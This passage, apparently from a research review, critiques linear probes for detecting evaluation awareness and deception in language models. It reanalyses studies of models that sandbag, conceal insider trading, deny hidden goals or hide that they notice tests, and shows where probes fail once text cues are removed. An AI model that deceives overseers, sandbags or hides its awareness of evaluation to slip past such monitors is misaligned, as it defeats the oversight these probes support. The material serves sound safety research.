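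*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures the effect of wording directly by putting twelve different framings around the same task texts. Six framings announce an evaluation and six describe ordinary deployment. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gives 36 directions per model. None of the framings is strange. For example, one evaluation framing places the model in a "supervised trial environment maintained by an oversight team", and one deployment framing describes the model as an agent partway through a job for a user and includes the sentence "There is no grader in this loop."

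Noël first compared the directions in ten models from four families. Directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68°.

The structure of the design explains where this figure comes from. Because the tasks are the same throughout, the direction for evaluation framing a and deployment framing b is

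w(a, b) = e(a) − d(b)

where e(a) and d(b) are the average activations under the two framings. Every such direction has a part common to all 36, a part specific to its evaluation framing and a part specific to its deployment framing. Noël found that these make up 27.3%, 39.9% and 31.5% of the variance of the directions. If all directions have the same length, two that share neither framing should then have a cosine of about 0.27, two with the same evaluation framing about 0.67, and two with the same deployment framing about 0.59. Each direction shares neither framing with 25 of the other 35, and shares one framing with the remaining ten. The weighted average of the three cosines is 0.375, just as Noël measured. Two researchers who each wrote both of their own framings would share neither, so the more relevant cosine for them is 0.27, or an angle of about 74°.

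A single task already gives a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set, so using more tasks would not bring the directions from different framings closer together. When Noël used only the last token's activation, the cosine between different framings was 0.3520, slightly lower than with averaged activations, so the framings do not dominate merely because they contribute many tokens to the average.

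In the contrast set of Nguyen and colleagues, a direction built from one question has a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction built from all of them, while directions built from two halves of the set have a cosine of 0.931 with each other. The questions vary in wording, so averaging over 203 of them already evens out some of the variation that Noël's design isolates. Noël counts the published set as a single choice of wording. That is fair in that another team would have written different questions, but the set may be a more stable choice than any one of the 36 framing pairs.

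### The correlation with model size

Noël then computed the score of every direction on the SAD prompts for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows three of the 36 results. All three use the "supervised trial environment" as the evaluation framing and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
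| Model behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first deployment framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with scale, while one who used the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

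High correlations are easy to get by chance from four points, so this could be noise. If every correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, the six pairs that share an evaluation framing would include both positive and negative correlations with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.969. This would happen for all six evaluation framings with probability 0.969⁶, or 0.83. Noise would therefore usually produce the pattern in Noël's data, where all six framings have correlations of both signs.

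Noël's better evidence comes from splitting the SAD prompts into random halves and computing the 36 slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. Because each half contains fewer prompts than the full set, Noël applied the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), which estimates a correlation of 0.874 for sets of the full size. A framing's slope is thus largely reproducible on new prompts.

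However, both halves use the same four models, and one unusual model can determine a slope through four points. In the last row of the table, the score drops between the first two models and then stays flat. The split-half test would reproduce that drop whether it was caused by the smallest model's size or by something else about that model. So Noël has shown that the framing affects how these four models rank, which is enough to undermine a ranking based on one framing. It is less clear that each framing has its own trend that would continue in other models.

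### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël analyzes the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed in the 1960s for problems like marking essays. An essay's mark depends on the student, but also on how strict the examiner is, how hard the topic is, and whether that examiner likes that student's style. The theory divides the variance of the marks among these sources and predicts how much more reliable the marks would become with more examiners or topics. Noël treats models as the students, framings as the examiners and four blocks of prompts as the topics. Four models, 36 framing pairs and four blocks give 576 scores.

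The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + framing + block + (model × framing) + (model × block) + (framing × block) + remainder

The model term is how far a model's average differs from the overall mean. The framing term is the shift that a framing gives to every model. The model × framing term covers cases where a framing raises some models more than others. In the table above, for example, the smallest model has the lowest of the four scores with the agent framing and the highest with the everyday chat.

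To compare models, a researcher needs the model term to be large relative to everything that can change their order. The framing and block terms can't do this, because they move all models equally. The reliability of a comparison that averages over k framings and n blocks is therefore

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mb)/n + σ²(r)/(kn)]

Here σ²(m) is the variance of the model term, σ²(mf) of the model × framing term, σ²(mb) of the model × block term, and σ²(r) of the remainder. A value of 1 means that the differences between models would stay the same with new framings and prompts, and a value near 0 means that the observed differences come almost entirely from the framings and prompts. Researchers often ask for at least 0.80.

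Noël found that the model term accounts for 0.8% of the total variance and that the reliability with one framing is 0.018. Adding more prompts can't fix this because it increases n, while the largest error term, σ²(mf), is divided only by k. Noël's published figures imply that if σ²(m) is 1, σ²(mf) is about 47, σ²(mb) about 3.4 and σ²(r) about 28. Putting these approximate values into the formula gives the following reliabilities.

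| Framings (k) | Blocks of prompts (n) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.80 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely changes the first figure. With unlimited framings and four blocks, the reliability would approach 0.541, because the differences in how models respond to particular prompts would remain. Reaching 0.80 takes more framings and more blocks. These figures are also calculated as if the framings were independent, but Noël's 36 pairs are not, because they combine only 12 texts. Noël accounts for this and estimates the reliability of the average over all 36 pairs at 0.257.

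Kendall's W, a simpler statistic, supports the same conclusion. It measures how similarly several judges rank the same objects, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Each of the 36 framing pairs gives a ranking of the four models, and W across these rankings is 0.066. Noël found a median W of 0.740 in simulated data of the same shape with real differences between the models.

Noël also estimates that about nine framings would be enough for a reliability of 0.80, a much more practical number than those in the table. This estimate assumes that the models really differ by as much as their published scores do, which Noël calls charitable. Manek's scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, whereas the models' averages over Noël's 36 pairs span only 0.023. The published scores come from a single contrast set, so part of their spread may be the effect that the extra framings are meant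 to average out. A separate calculation that allows for the crossing of the two kinds of framing puts the requirement at 56 evaluation framings.

Using only one framing is still common. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six models using 16 prompt pairs that contrast "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Noël's analysis doesn't affect the finding that all six models contain some information that separates the prompts, because that finding doesn't depend on ranking the models, but it does bear on the differences between their scores.

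### Other models and other framings

The main coefficients come from four models of one family, which is too few to estimate well how much models vary. Noël later repeated the design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, an open model family from a different developer.

| Models | Range of correlation with log size | Positive | Model's share of variance | Reliability, one framing | σ²(mf) / σ²(mb) |
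|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

Noël recalculated the Qwen2.5 reliability for this comparison, so it differs from 0.018. In every family, the correlation is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the reliability with one framing is far below 0.80, but the sizes of the effects vary a great deal. The model's share of the variance is 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, and five out of six framing pairs in OLMo-2 show a positive correlation with size. Ten framings would be enough for OLMo-2 to reach a reliability of 0.80 on the measured variances, without the charitable assumption. The finding that about 1% of the score belongs to the model therefore comes from four Qwen2.5 models and does not describe every family.

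Comparisons between families are even less certain. In a fit with seven models from three families, Noël obtained a reliability of 0.00002 for comparing families with one framing. Adding the three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so a difference in size can look like a difference between families. That is a good reason, but the coefficient changed so much with three added models that it is hard to rely on either value.

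Noël's framings may also be too varied. Twelve deliberately different texts will have more variance between them than the texts researchers would normally write. Noël replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both lie within the range from the 36 pairs, but this is a weak defence because that range covers nearly every possible correlation. A better test would be to collect the framings that different research groups have used and run all of them on the same models. Noël acknowledges that the size of the framing effect is specific to this set of texts.

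### Choices the papers do not state

To reproduce the published scores, Noël had to make several decisions that the papers leave open. Does the maximum run over all layers, or only the inner ones? Does the average over tokens include those that contain only a space, or the special token that opens every prompt? Does the code cut off long prompts, and which character does the prompt file use to end a line? Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all compatible with the published descriptions, and added the version to the analysis as another source of variance. It accounted for 27.5% of the total, more than any other single source. (Noël's complaint isn't entirely fair to Manek, who does report leaving out the opening token.)

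Even very small details can matter. A file conversion in Noël's project once changed the line endings in the prompts, so the model's tokenizer split the text differently, and the sign of a main result changed.

The instruction that precedes a prompt can change the score. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an undated blog post on the Gemma models, reports that the earlier studies used this instruction differently. Both told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment, but Nguyen and colleagues did so only when building the direction, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues also did so when testing on SAD. The blog's author tried all four combinations of including or omitting the instruction at each stage on Gemma 3. Including it when building the direction lowered the AUROC of the model with 1 billion parameters but raised that of the model with 4 billion, where it also moved the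 best layer from the first to one near the end. The instruction can therefore create or remove a trend with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues had also found that the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, substantially changed the peak score of GPT-OSS-20B.

As with the framings, the 27.5% depends on which versions Noël chose to write. But unlike the wording of a framing, most of these choices have nothing to do with the concept, and releasing the exact code and prompt files would show which ones the researchers made. Manek released a notebook, but it contains two ways of presenting the prompts to the model, as a system instruction and as a user's message, and doesn't show which produced the published numbers.

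### Scores without the concept

Even a reliable score needs a baseline. Since the score is a maximum over dozens of layers and ignores the sign, a direction that carries no information about evaluation will still score above 0. Noël estimated how far above by scrambling the published contrast set. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all n questions. The content-free direction is

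d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The prompts, layers and averaging all stay the same, but the direction no longer distinguishes the answers that signal testing from those that signal deployment.

Noël computed this baseline for four Qwen2.5 models with both ways of presenting the prompts from Manek's notebook. The average content-free score ranged from 70% of the published score for the smallest model (0.148 against 0.211) to 116% for the 7-billion-parameter model (0.220 against 0.190). With the prompts as system instructions, one of the four models had a published score at least two standard deviations above its baseline. With the prompts as user messages, two of the other models did.

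Random directions can score this well because the two groups of SAD prompts differ in so many ways that most directions pick up some of the difference. The prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on word counts, and it had an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it had not seen. Words such as "choices" and "would" predicted testing, while "write" and "me" predicted deployment. Devbunova found the same confound between context and format in benchmark questions, but here it is in the prompts used to score the probe.

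Nguyen and colleagues had looked for such shortcuts. Classifiers based on prompt length and on the number of special characters had AUROCs of 0.584 and 0.598, well below their probe's 0.816, so they concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. The word counts show that these two baselines were much too weak. The comparison doesn't prove that the probe relies on format, because the word classifier learned from labelled SAD prompts and the probe did not. But it makes a high score on SAD poor evidence of evaluation awareness, and averaging over more framings would not change that.

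### The published claims after reanalysis

Noël concludes that Chaudhary and colleagues' main result still holds. They reported a correlation of +0.600 between score and model size. Noël estimated how much of each score came from picking the best of many layers (a median of 30%) and subtracted it. The correlation fell only to +0.561, because the gain from picking the best layer hardly grows with model size.

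That is a fairly mild test. Noël did not rerun the 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, so they have not been tested with the content-free baseline or the 36 framings. A correlation of 0.561 also leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained, which is too much for a law that could forecast the awareness of future models. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models from the correlation, partly because of reports that the models' training data contained benchmark questions. Their appendix shows that these models didn't follow the trend. In Noël's data, the small Qwen2.5 models outscore the large ones with exactly half of the 36 framing pairs. Contaminated training data should matter whatever the framing, so the anomaly may have come more from the prompts than from contamination, though Noël doesn't claim to have shown this.

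Manek's most striking claim was that the layer with the highest AUROC in Qwen2.5 was 96–97% of the way through the network in the 1.5 and 3 billion parameter models, but only 2–3% of the way through in the 14 and 32 billion parameter models. Manek suggested that larger models might recognise the context of a prompt in much earlier layers. Noël resampled the prompts and found that the best layer moved across a median of 26% of the network and a maximum of 83%. Many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data determine which one is highest. Noël concludes that the depth of the best layer may well shift with model size, but that this method cannot establish that it does.

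This leaves the claim unresolved. A typical movement of 26% is much smaller than a shift from 97% to 2%, so the claim depends on how stable the best layer is in the particular models at either end. The peak AUROCs in Noël's resampling ranged from 0.675 to 0.873, which suggests that it did not include Manek's two larger Gemma 2 models, whose published peaks were 0.660 and 0.586. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that the largest Qwen2.5 model peaked at the second layer, but they used the same contrast set and test prompts.

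Noël's explanation, that the two studies found opposite trends because of the wording of their prompts, is less convincing. Both studies built their probes from the same 203 questions, so the wording of the contrast set can't be the reason. But the trends come from different models, with no version in common after Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen2.5, and the studies may have placed different instructions around the questions. Either difference could explain the opposite trends.

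Noël also reports that two of the released score files seem to have their rows and columns swapped. Using the files as they are reproduces the published figure, but swapping them back changes the sign of the relationship with size. Noël doesn't name the study concerned but contacted both groups about the problem. Neither seems to have replied publicly.

### A test with different labels

All of these scores depend on SAD's labels, which record where a prompt came from, not whether the model took it for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) obtained labels from a model's own behaviour in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to use activations recorded before the model wrote its reasoning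 to predict whether the symbol would appear.

Four of their probes were mean differences between evaluation and deployment prompts, each from a different contrast set. One used the same 16 pairs as Heidari and colleagues. Each probe's median AUROC over four collections of test prompts was between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four probes scored below 0.5 on real chat requests. The 16-pair probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but the prompts there began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A mean-difference probe built from the model's reasoning did somewhat better, with a median AUROC of 0.661. Its positive examples were passages in which the original model had said it might be in a test.

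These results come from one specially trained model, and the researchers built the probes on its original version, so the training may have moved the relevant directions. The symbol is also linked much more strongly to obvious signs of a test question than to signs of a safety test. Still, all four contrast sets failed on the same labels. If that holds for other models, averaging over many framings would make the score more consistent without making it a better measure of whether the model has noticed the test.

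## Contrasts made by instructing the model to deceive

Researchers can study deception by telling the model to deceive, which is simpler than describing a situation, as they must do to signal an evaluation. Instructions are also useful because language models seldom deceive people spontaneously, and when they seem to, it is often unclear whether the deception was intentional.

The standard probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something, such as hiding an illegal trade from a manager. The researchers built their probe from a much simpler contrast, adapted from earlier work by Zou and colleagues.

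### From an instruction to a probe

The researchers insert a plain fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", as the model's reply in two conversations. One begins with the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world." The other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". The researchers run the model over both conversations and record the activation at one layer for each token of the reply except the last five. They then train a logistic regression probe to predict from these activations which system prompt was present. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over its tokens.

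Both groups contain the same replies, so topic, length and format can't distinguish them. The activations differ only because attention carries information from the system prompt to the later tokens. But the "dishonest" examples are the beginnings of ordinary statements, labeled only by the instruction that came before them, so none of the training examples contains a deception.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) say in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that dropping a statement's last five tokens stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true. At "The blue whale is the", for example, the model could still go on to tell the truth or a lie. But truth couldn't predict the label even with the full statement, because every statement appears under both prompts. Dropping the tokens does make it harder for the probe to learn to detect disobedience, which it could otherwise do when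 a complete true statement follows an instruction to be dishonest. Even so, a long statement may be recognisably true before its last five tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on prompts that differed by one word, yet it had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test). They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that only 1% of ordinary responses should exceed.

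Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary responses, but the probe classifies each response by its average token score. With a threshold based on these averages, the probe's detection rate for deceptive responses in a role-playing test fell to 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROCs.

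The probe also raised false alarms on completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They cite Levy's analysis of similar classifiers, which seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception is also in doubt. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that it was weaker than transfer from spontaneous to instructed deception.

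### What explains the differences between 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, layer, training facts and choice of tokens. They then used analysis of variance to measure how much of the variance in the probes' scores came from each factor, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source of variance in AUROC | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
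|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of system prompts. Sixteen follow a published taxonomy of deception, with one pair for each type. For concealment, for example, the honest prompt instructs the model to be transparent about the basis for its claims, and the deceptive one instructs it to "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context." Another 34 pairs keep the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty but vary the framing. Some assign the model an identity or a role, some contain only a single instruction such as "Always tell lies", and some repeat a short instruction many times. The last seven are control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-play, ignorance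 and protecting privacy.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says, because changing the instructions matters much more than changing the facts. But every fact appears under both prompts, so whatever it adds to the activations cancels out of a mean difference, just as the tasks did with Noël's evaluation framings. Logistic regression doesn't cancel it exactly, but a feature that is equally common in both groups doesn't help separate them. The 2.5% would therefore be small whether the probe detected intent, a persona or the word "dishonest".

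The 70.6% also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. If the standard deviation of AUROC across instruction pairs had been half as large, the pairs' variance would have been a quarter as large. With everything else unchanged, their share would have been 17.65 / (17.65 + 29.4), or 37.5%. Including the control pairs would push the share up, since there is no reason to expect a contrast about joking to detect lies.

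The layer's share of the variance also depends on which layers are tested. Natarajan and colleagues tried layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, all in the middle or later part of the network. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.3 70B and found an AUROC of 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22. A wider range of layers could therefore have given the layer a much larger share. If the standard deviation across layers had been three times as large, the layer would have accounted for 20% of the variance and the instruction pair for 58%.

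The close agreement between Gemma and Llama doesn't remove this dependence, because the researchers tested the same set of variations on both. It does show that the instruction pair matters in more than one model. For someone building a probe, trying another pair of instructions is still likely to change the result more than trying another list of facts.

### Choosing a pair for each kind of deception

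Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses, including five from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose using separate examples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy pair separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

The largest gain was on MASK's questions about well-known facts, where a pair about giving convenient answers under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The default probe tended to rate honest answers on these questions as more deceptive than lies, so reversing its direction alone would have raised the AUROC to 0.626. On the sandbagging data, the default pair scored 0.518 and the best pair, about concealment, scored 0.657. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC above 0.96 for sandbagging, but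 on their own examples from a larger model.

The mean of 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose the winning pairs using the same data they scored them on. Some of the gain would appear even if all the pairs were equally good. The sandbagging data contains 74 honest and 127 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.042. The best of 16 independent probes with no real ability would score about 0.575 on average. The actual probes' scores are correlated, which makes the expected gain from chance smaller, so chance accounts for at most about half of the improvement on this dataset.

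Natarajan and colleagues call the figure an oracle result. In one of two checks, they split each dataset in half, chose the best pair on one half, and looked at its rank on the other. It came first again in 45% of the splits, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. The differences between pairs are therefore largely real, but finding the best pair this way requires labelled examples of the deception one wants to detect.

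The other check tested whether a researcher who knows the type of deception in advance can pick the right pair. For each of the 16 types, Natarajan and colleagues prompted a model to produce responses with and without that kind of deception, using different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where chance would give about three, and beat the default probe for 12. The names of the pairs are therefore somewhat informative, though for types such as evasion and forgery many of the other probes also did well. The test responses, like the probes, came from instructions to deceive. The synthetic data can't establish that choosing pairs in advance would achieve 0.797 on the ten original datasets, although the researchers say the check confirms this.

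More varied pairs do not seem to make a better general detector. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' contrasts and tested them on prompted lies in 31 models. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the default pair. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B. The test mixed many reasons for lying, so these results don't contradict the case for matching a probe to a particular threat.

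Natarajan and colleagues give no AUROC for the control pairs, so their controls don't show how much of the AUROC is related to deception. They report that the control probes' scores correlate with one another and form a separate cluster from the deception probes' scores, and they take this as a sign that the deception directions are meaningful. The separate clusters show that the two kinds of probe rank responses differently, but not which kind ranks them better. If the role-play pair had also reached 0.689, the default pair's score would be poor evidence that it detects deception.

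### When the text no longer gives the behaviour away

A probe trained on traces of an instruction may need similar traces to work. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports tests of this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In many evaluations, the text reveals the behaviour because the system prompt requests it or the model describes it in its reasoning. Researchers who test monitors that read a model's output normally filter out such passages. Filtering them out for probes lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

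The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without stating it. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations. For sandbagging it was 0.51, little better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluations.

Another explanation for such results is that the trained models don't believe their answers are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model trained to give wrong answers may give them by reflex. Cooney and colleagues tried to exclude this by training 13 models that explicitly reason about a secret and then deny it in their answers. Some believe that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52 on the trained models, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies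 in the original models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated them.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme case, in which the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. They conclude that the probes depend on vocabulary. That seems right, but guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The probes still separated the two groups, but in reverse order, and flipping their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90.

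A probe can detect a lie without help from the text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie in one model and true in the other, and the researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models could differ in other ways, but the probe also distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The probe was a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, trained on about 153,000 transcripts, and not a linear probe built from one pair of instructions. The result suggests that the activations contained the information, but it doesn't show whether finding it required the better training data or the more flexible probe.

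### Intent, persona, instruction or fiction

The best evidence that an instruction-pair probe detects intent comes from tests with no instruction to deceive. In the insider-trading test, the model can act on an illegal tip and then lie to its manager. Smith and colleagues object that the prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot, so it may be playing a deceptive character without trying to mislead the real user. The default pair has a similar problem because both of its prompts begin with "Pretend".

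Cooney and colleagues' gender experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects intent to deceive. Besides the trained models, they tested an untrained model whose system prompt told it the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. The model stated the gender in its reasoning and then denied knowing it in its answer, a clear case of a knowing lie. Yet the instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The prompt doesn't explicitly ask the model to be dishonest, so a probe tuned to instructions that do could easily miss the lie.

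Von Klinski and colleagues tested the persona explanation. They asked models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Truthful and false answers initially followed different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which the false answer has another property that usually goes with truth. In the table, an AUROC below 0.5 means the default probe tends to rate the truthful answer as more deceptive.

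| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different system prompts | 0.862 | 0.947 | 0.915 |
| Same character's prompt | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| False answer is more likely | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| False answer matches a character's belief | 0.747 | 0.179 | 0.883 |
| False answer follows the instruction | 0.170 | 0.074 | 0.285 |

The fall between the first two rows is only partly a failure. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. But a conspiracy theorist who denies the Moon landing isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent shouldn't flag the denial. Smith and colleagues also found that some prompts seem to change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim.

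Persona can't be the whole explanation, however. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, the probe's AUROC on Llama was 0.819, so it does respond to the answers themselves. A false answer disobeys the assistant's prompt but obeys the character's, so a probe sensitive to both falsehood and disobedience would do well under the assistant's prompt and poorly under the character's.

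The last row of the table supports this. That test tells the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Neither the prompt nor the answers involve an intention to deceive, so a probe for intent should score about 0.5. Instead, the probe gave the correct answer a higher deception score in most comparisons on all three models. This would be expected if the probe had learned during training that a true statement after an instruction to be dishonest is a form of disobedience.

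Disobedience may also explain the default probe's poor result on MASK. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe built from instructions to state facts or their opposites did not. The false alarms on fiction need a different explanation. Neither a dishonest person's statements nor a story has to match the world, and the default pair contains nothing that would train a probe to distinguish them.

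More than one of these readings can apply to a single direction. Von Klinski and colleagues reduced this mixing by varying truth and obedience independently. They added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, inserted both possible answers, and labelled each by whether it was correct. When tested on both answers placed after the character's prompt, the resulting linear probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on the Gemma models. But this probe detects false statements and is no longer meant to detect intent. Passing the three additional tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will pass the test with both answers. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three, but 0.171 on the test with both answers.

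## Null baselines for a probe's score

Whether an AUROC of 0.8 is impressive for a deception probe depends on what a direction unrelated to deception would score on the same prompts. To get a null baseline for this comparison, researchers remove one part of the procedure, repeat the rest, and measure how much of the score remains.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What it removes | What a higher real score shows |
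|---|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | Activations, type of probe | The meaning of the labels | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Untrained network | Text, labels, architecture | Whatever training put into the weights | Training made the label easier to read |
| Shuffled labels | Activations, type of probe | The link between examples and labels | Something in the activations goes with the label |
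| Random direction | Activations, labels | The choice of direction | This direction separates the groups better than an arbitrary one |
| Text-only classifier | Text, labels | The activations | The activations reveal more than the chosen text features |

A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a probe that detects benchmark format instead of evaluation would easily beat a shuffled-label baseline, because the format correlates with the real labels.

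### Control tasks

The best-known baseline comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector with about 97% accuracy. But with nearly a million labelled words to train on, a probe might simply learn which words are usually nouns.

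To measure how well a probe can memorise each word's tag, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, keeping the tags' overall frequencies the same as in the real task. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the data is tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe has to guess the tags of words that never appear in its training data, which limits the accuracy it can achieve. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

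| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary one, so its small advantage on the real task is weak evidence that it found grammatical information the linear probe missed. But selectivity does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from ELMo, because a probe that could memorise 71.2% of random tags may not have used memorisation to predict the real ones.

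Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random word labels are an odd control for grammar. A probe needs the sentence to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives the word the same tag. A lookup table with no learned parameters is therefore an ideal solution to the control task. They also object to choosing probes by selectivity, because this favours probes that are bad at memorising, and knowing a language requires a lot of memorisation.

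Control accuracy also depends on the layer being probed. Hewitt and Liang found that moving the same type of probe from ELMo's first layer to its second lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.6 points but raised selectivity from 26.0 to 31.4. Control accuracy must therefore have fallen from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain that layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real task.

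*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed that this dependence can be misleading. Besides ordinary probes, the paper tested a method that places 200 trainable vectors before the input and reads the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. Every method was run on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

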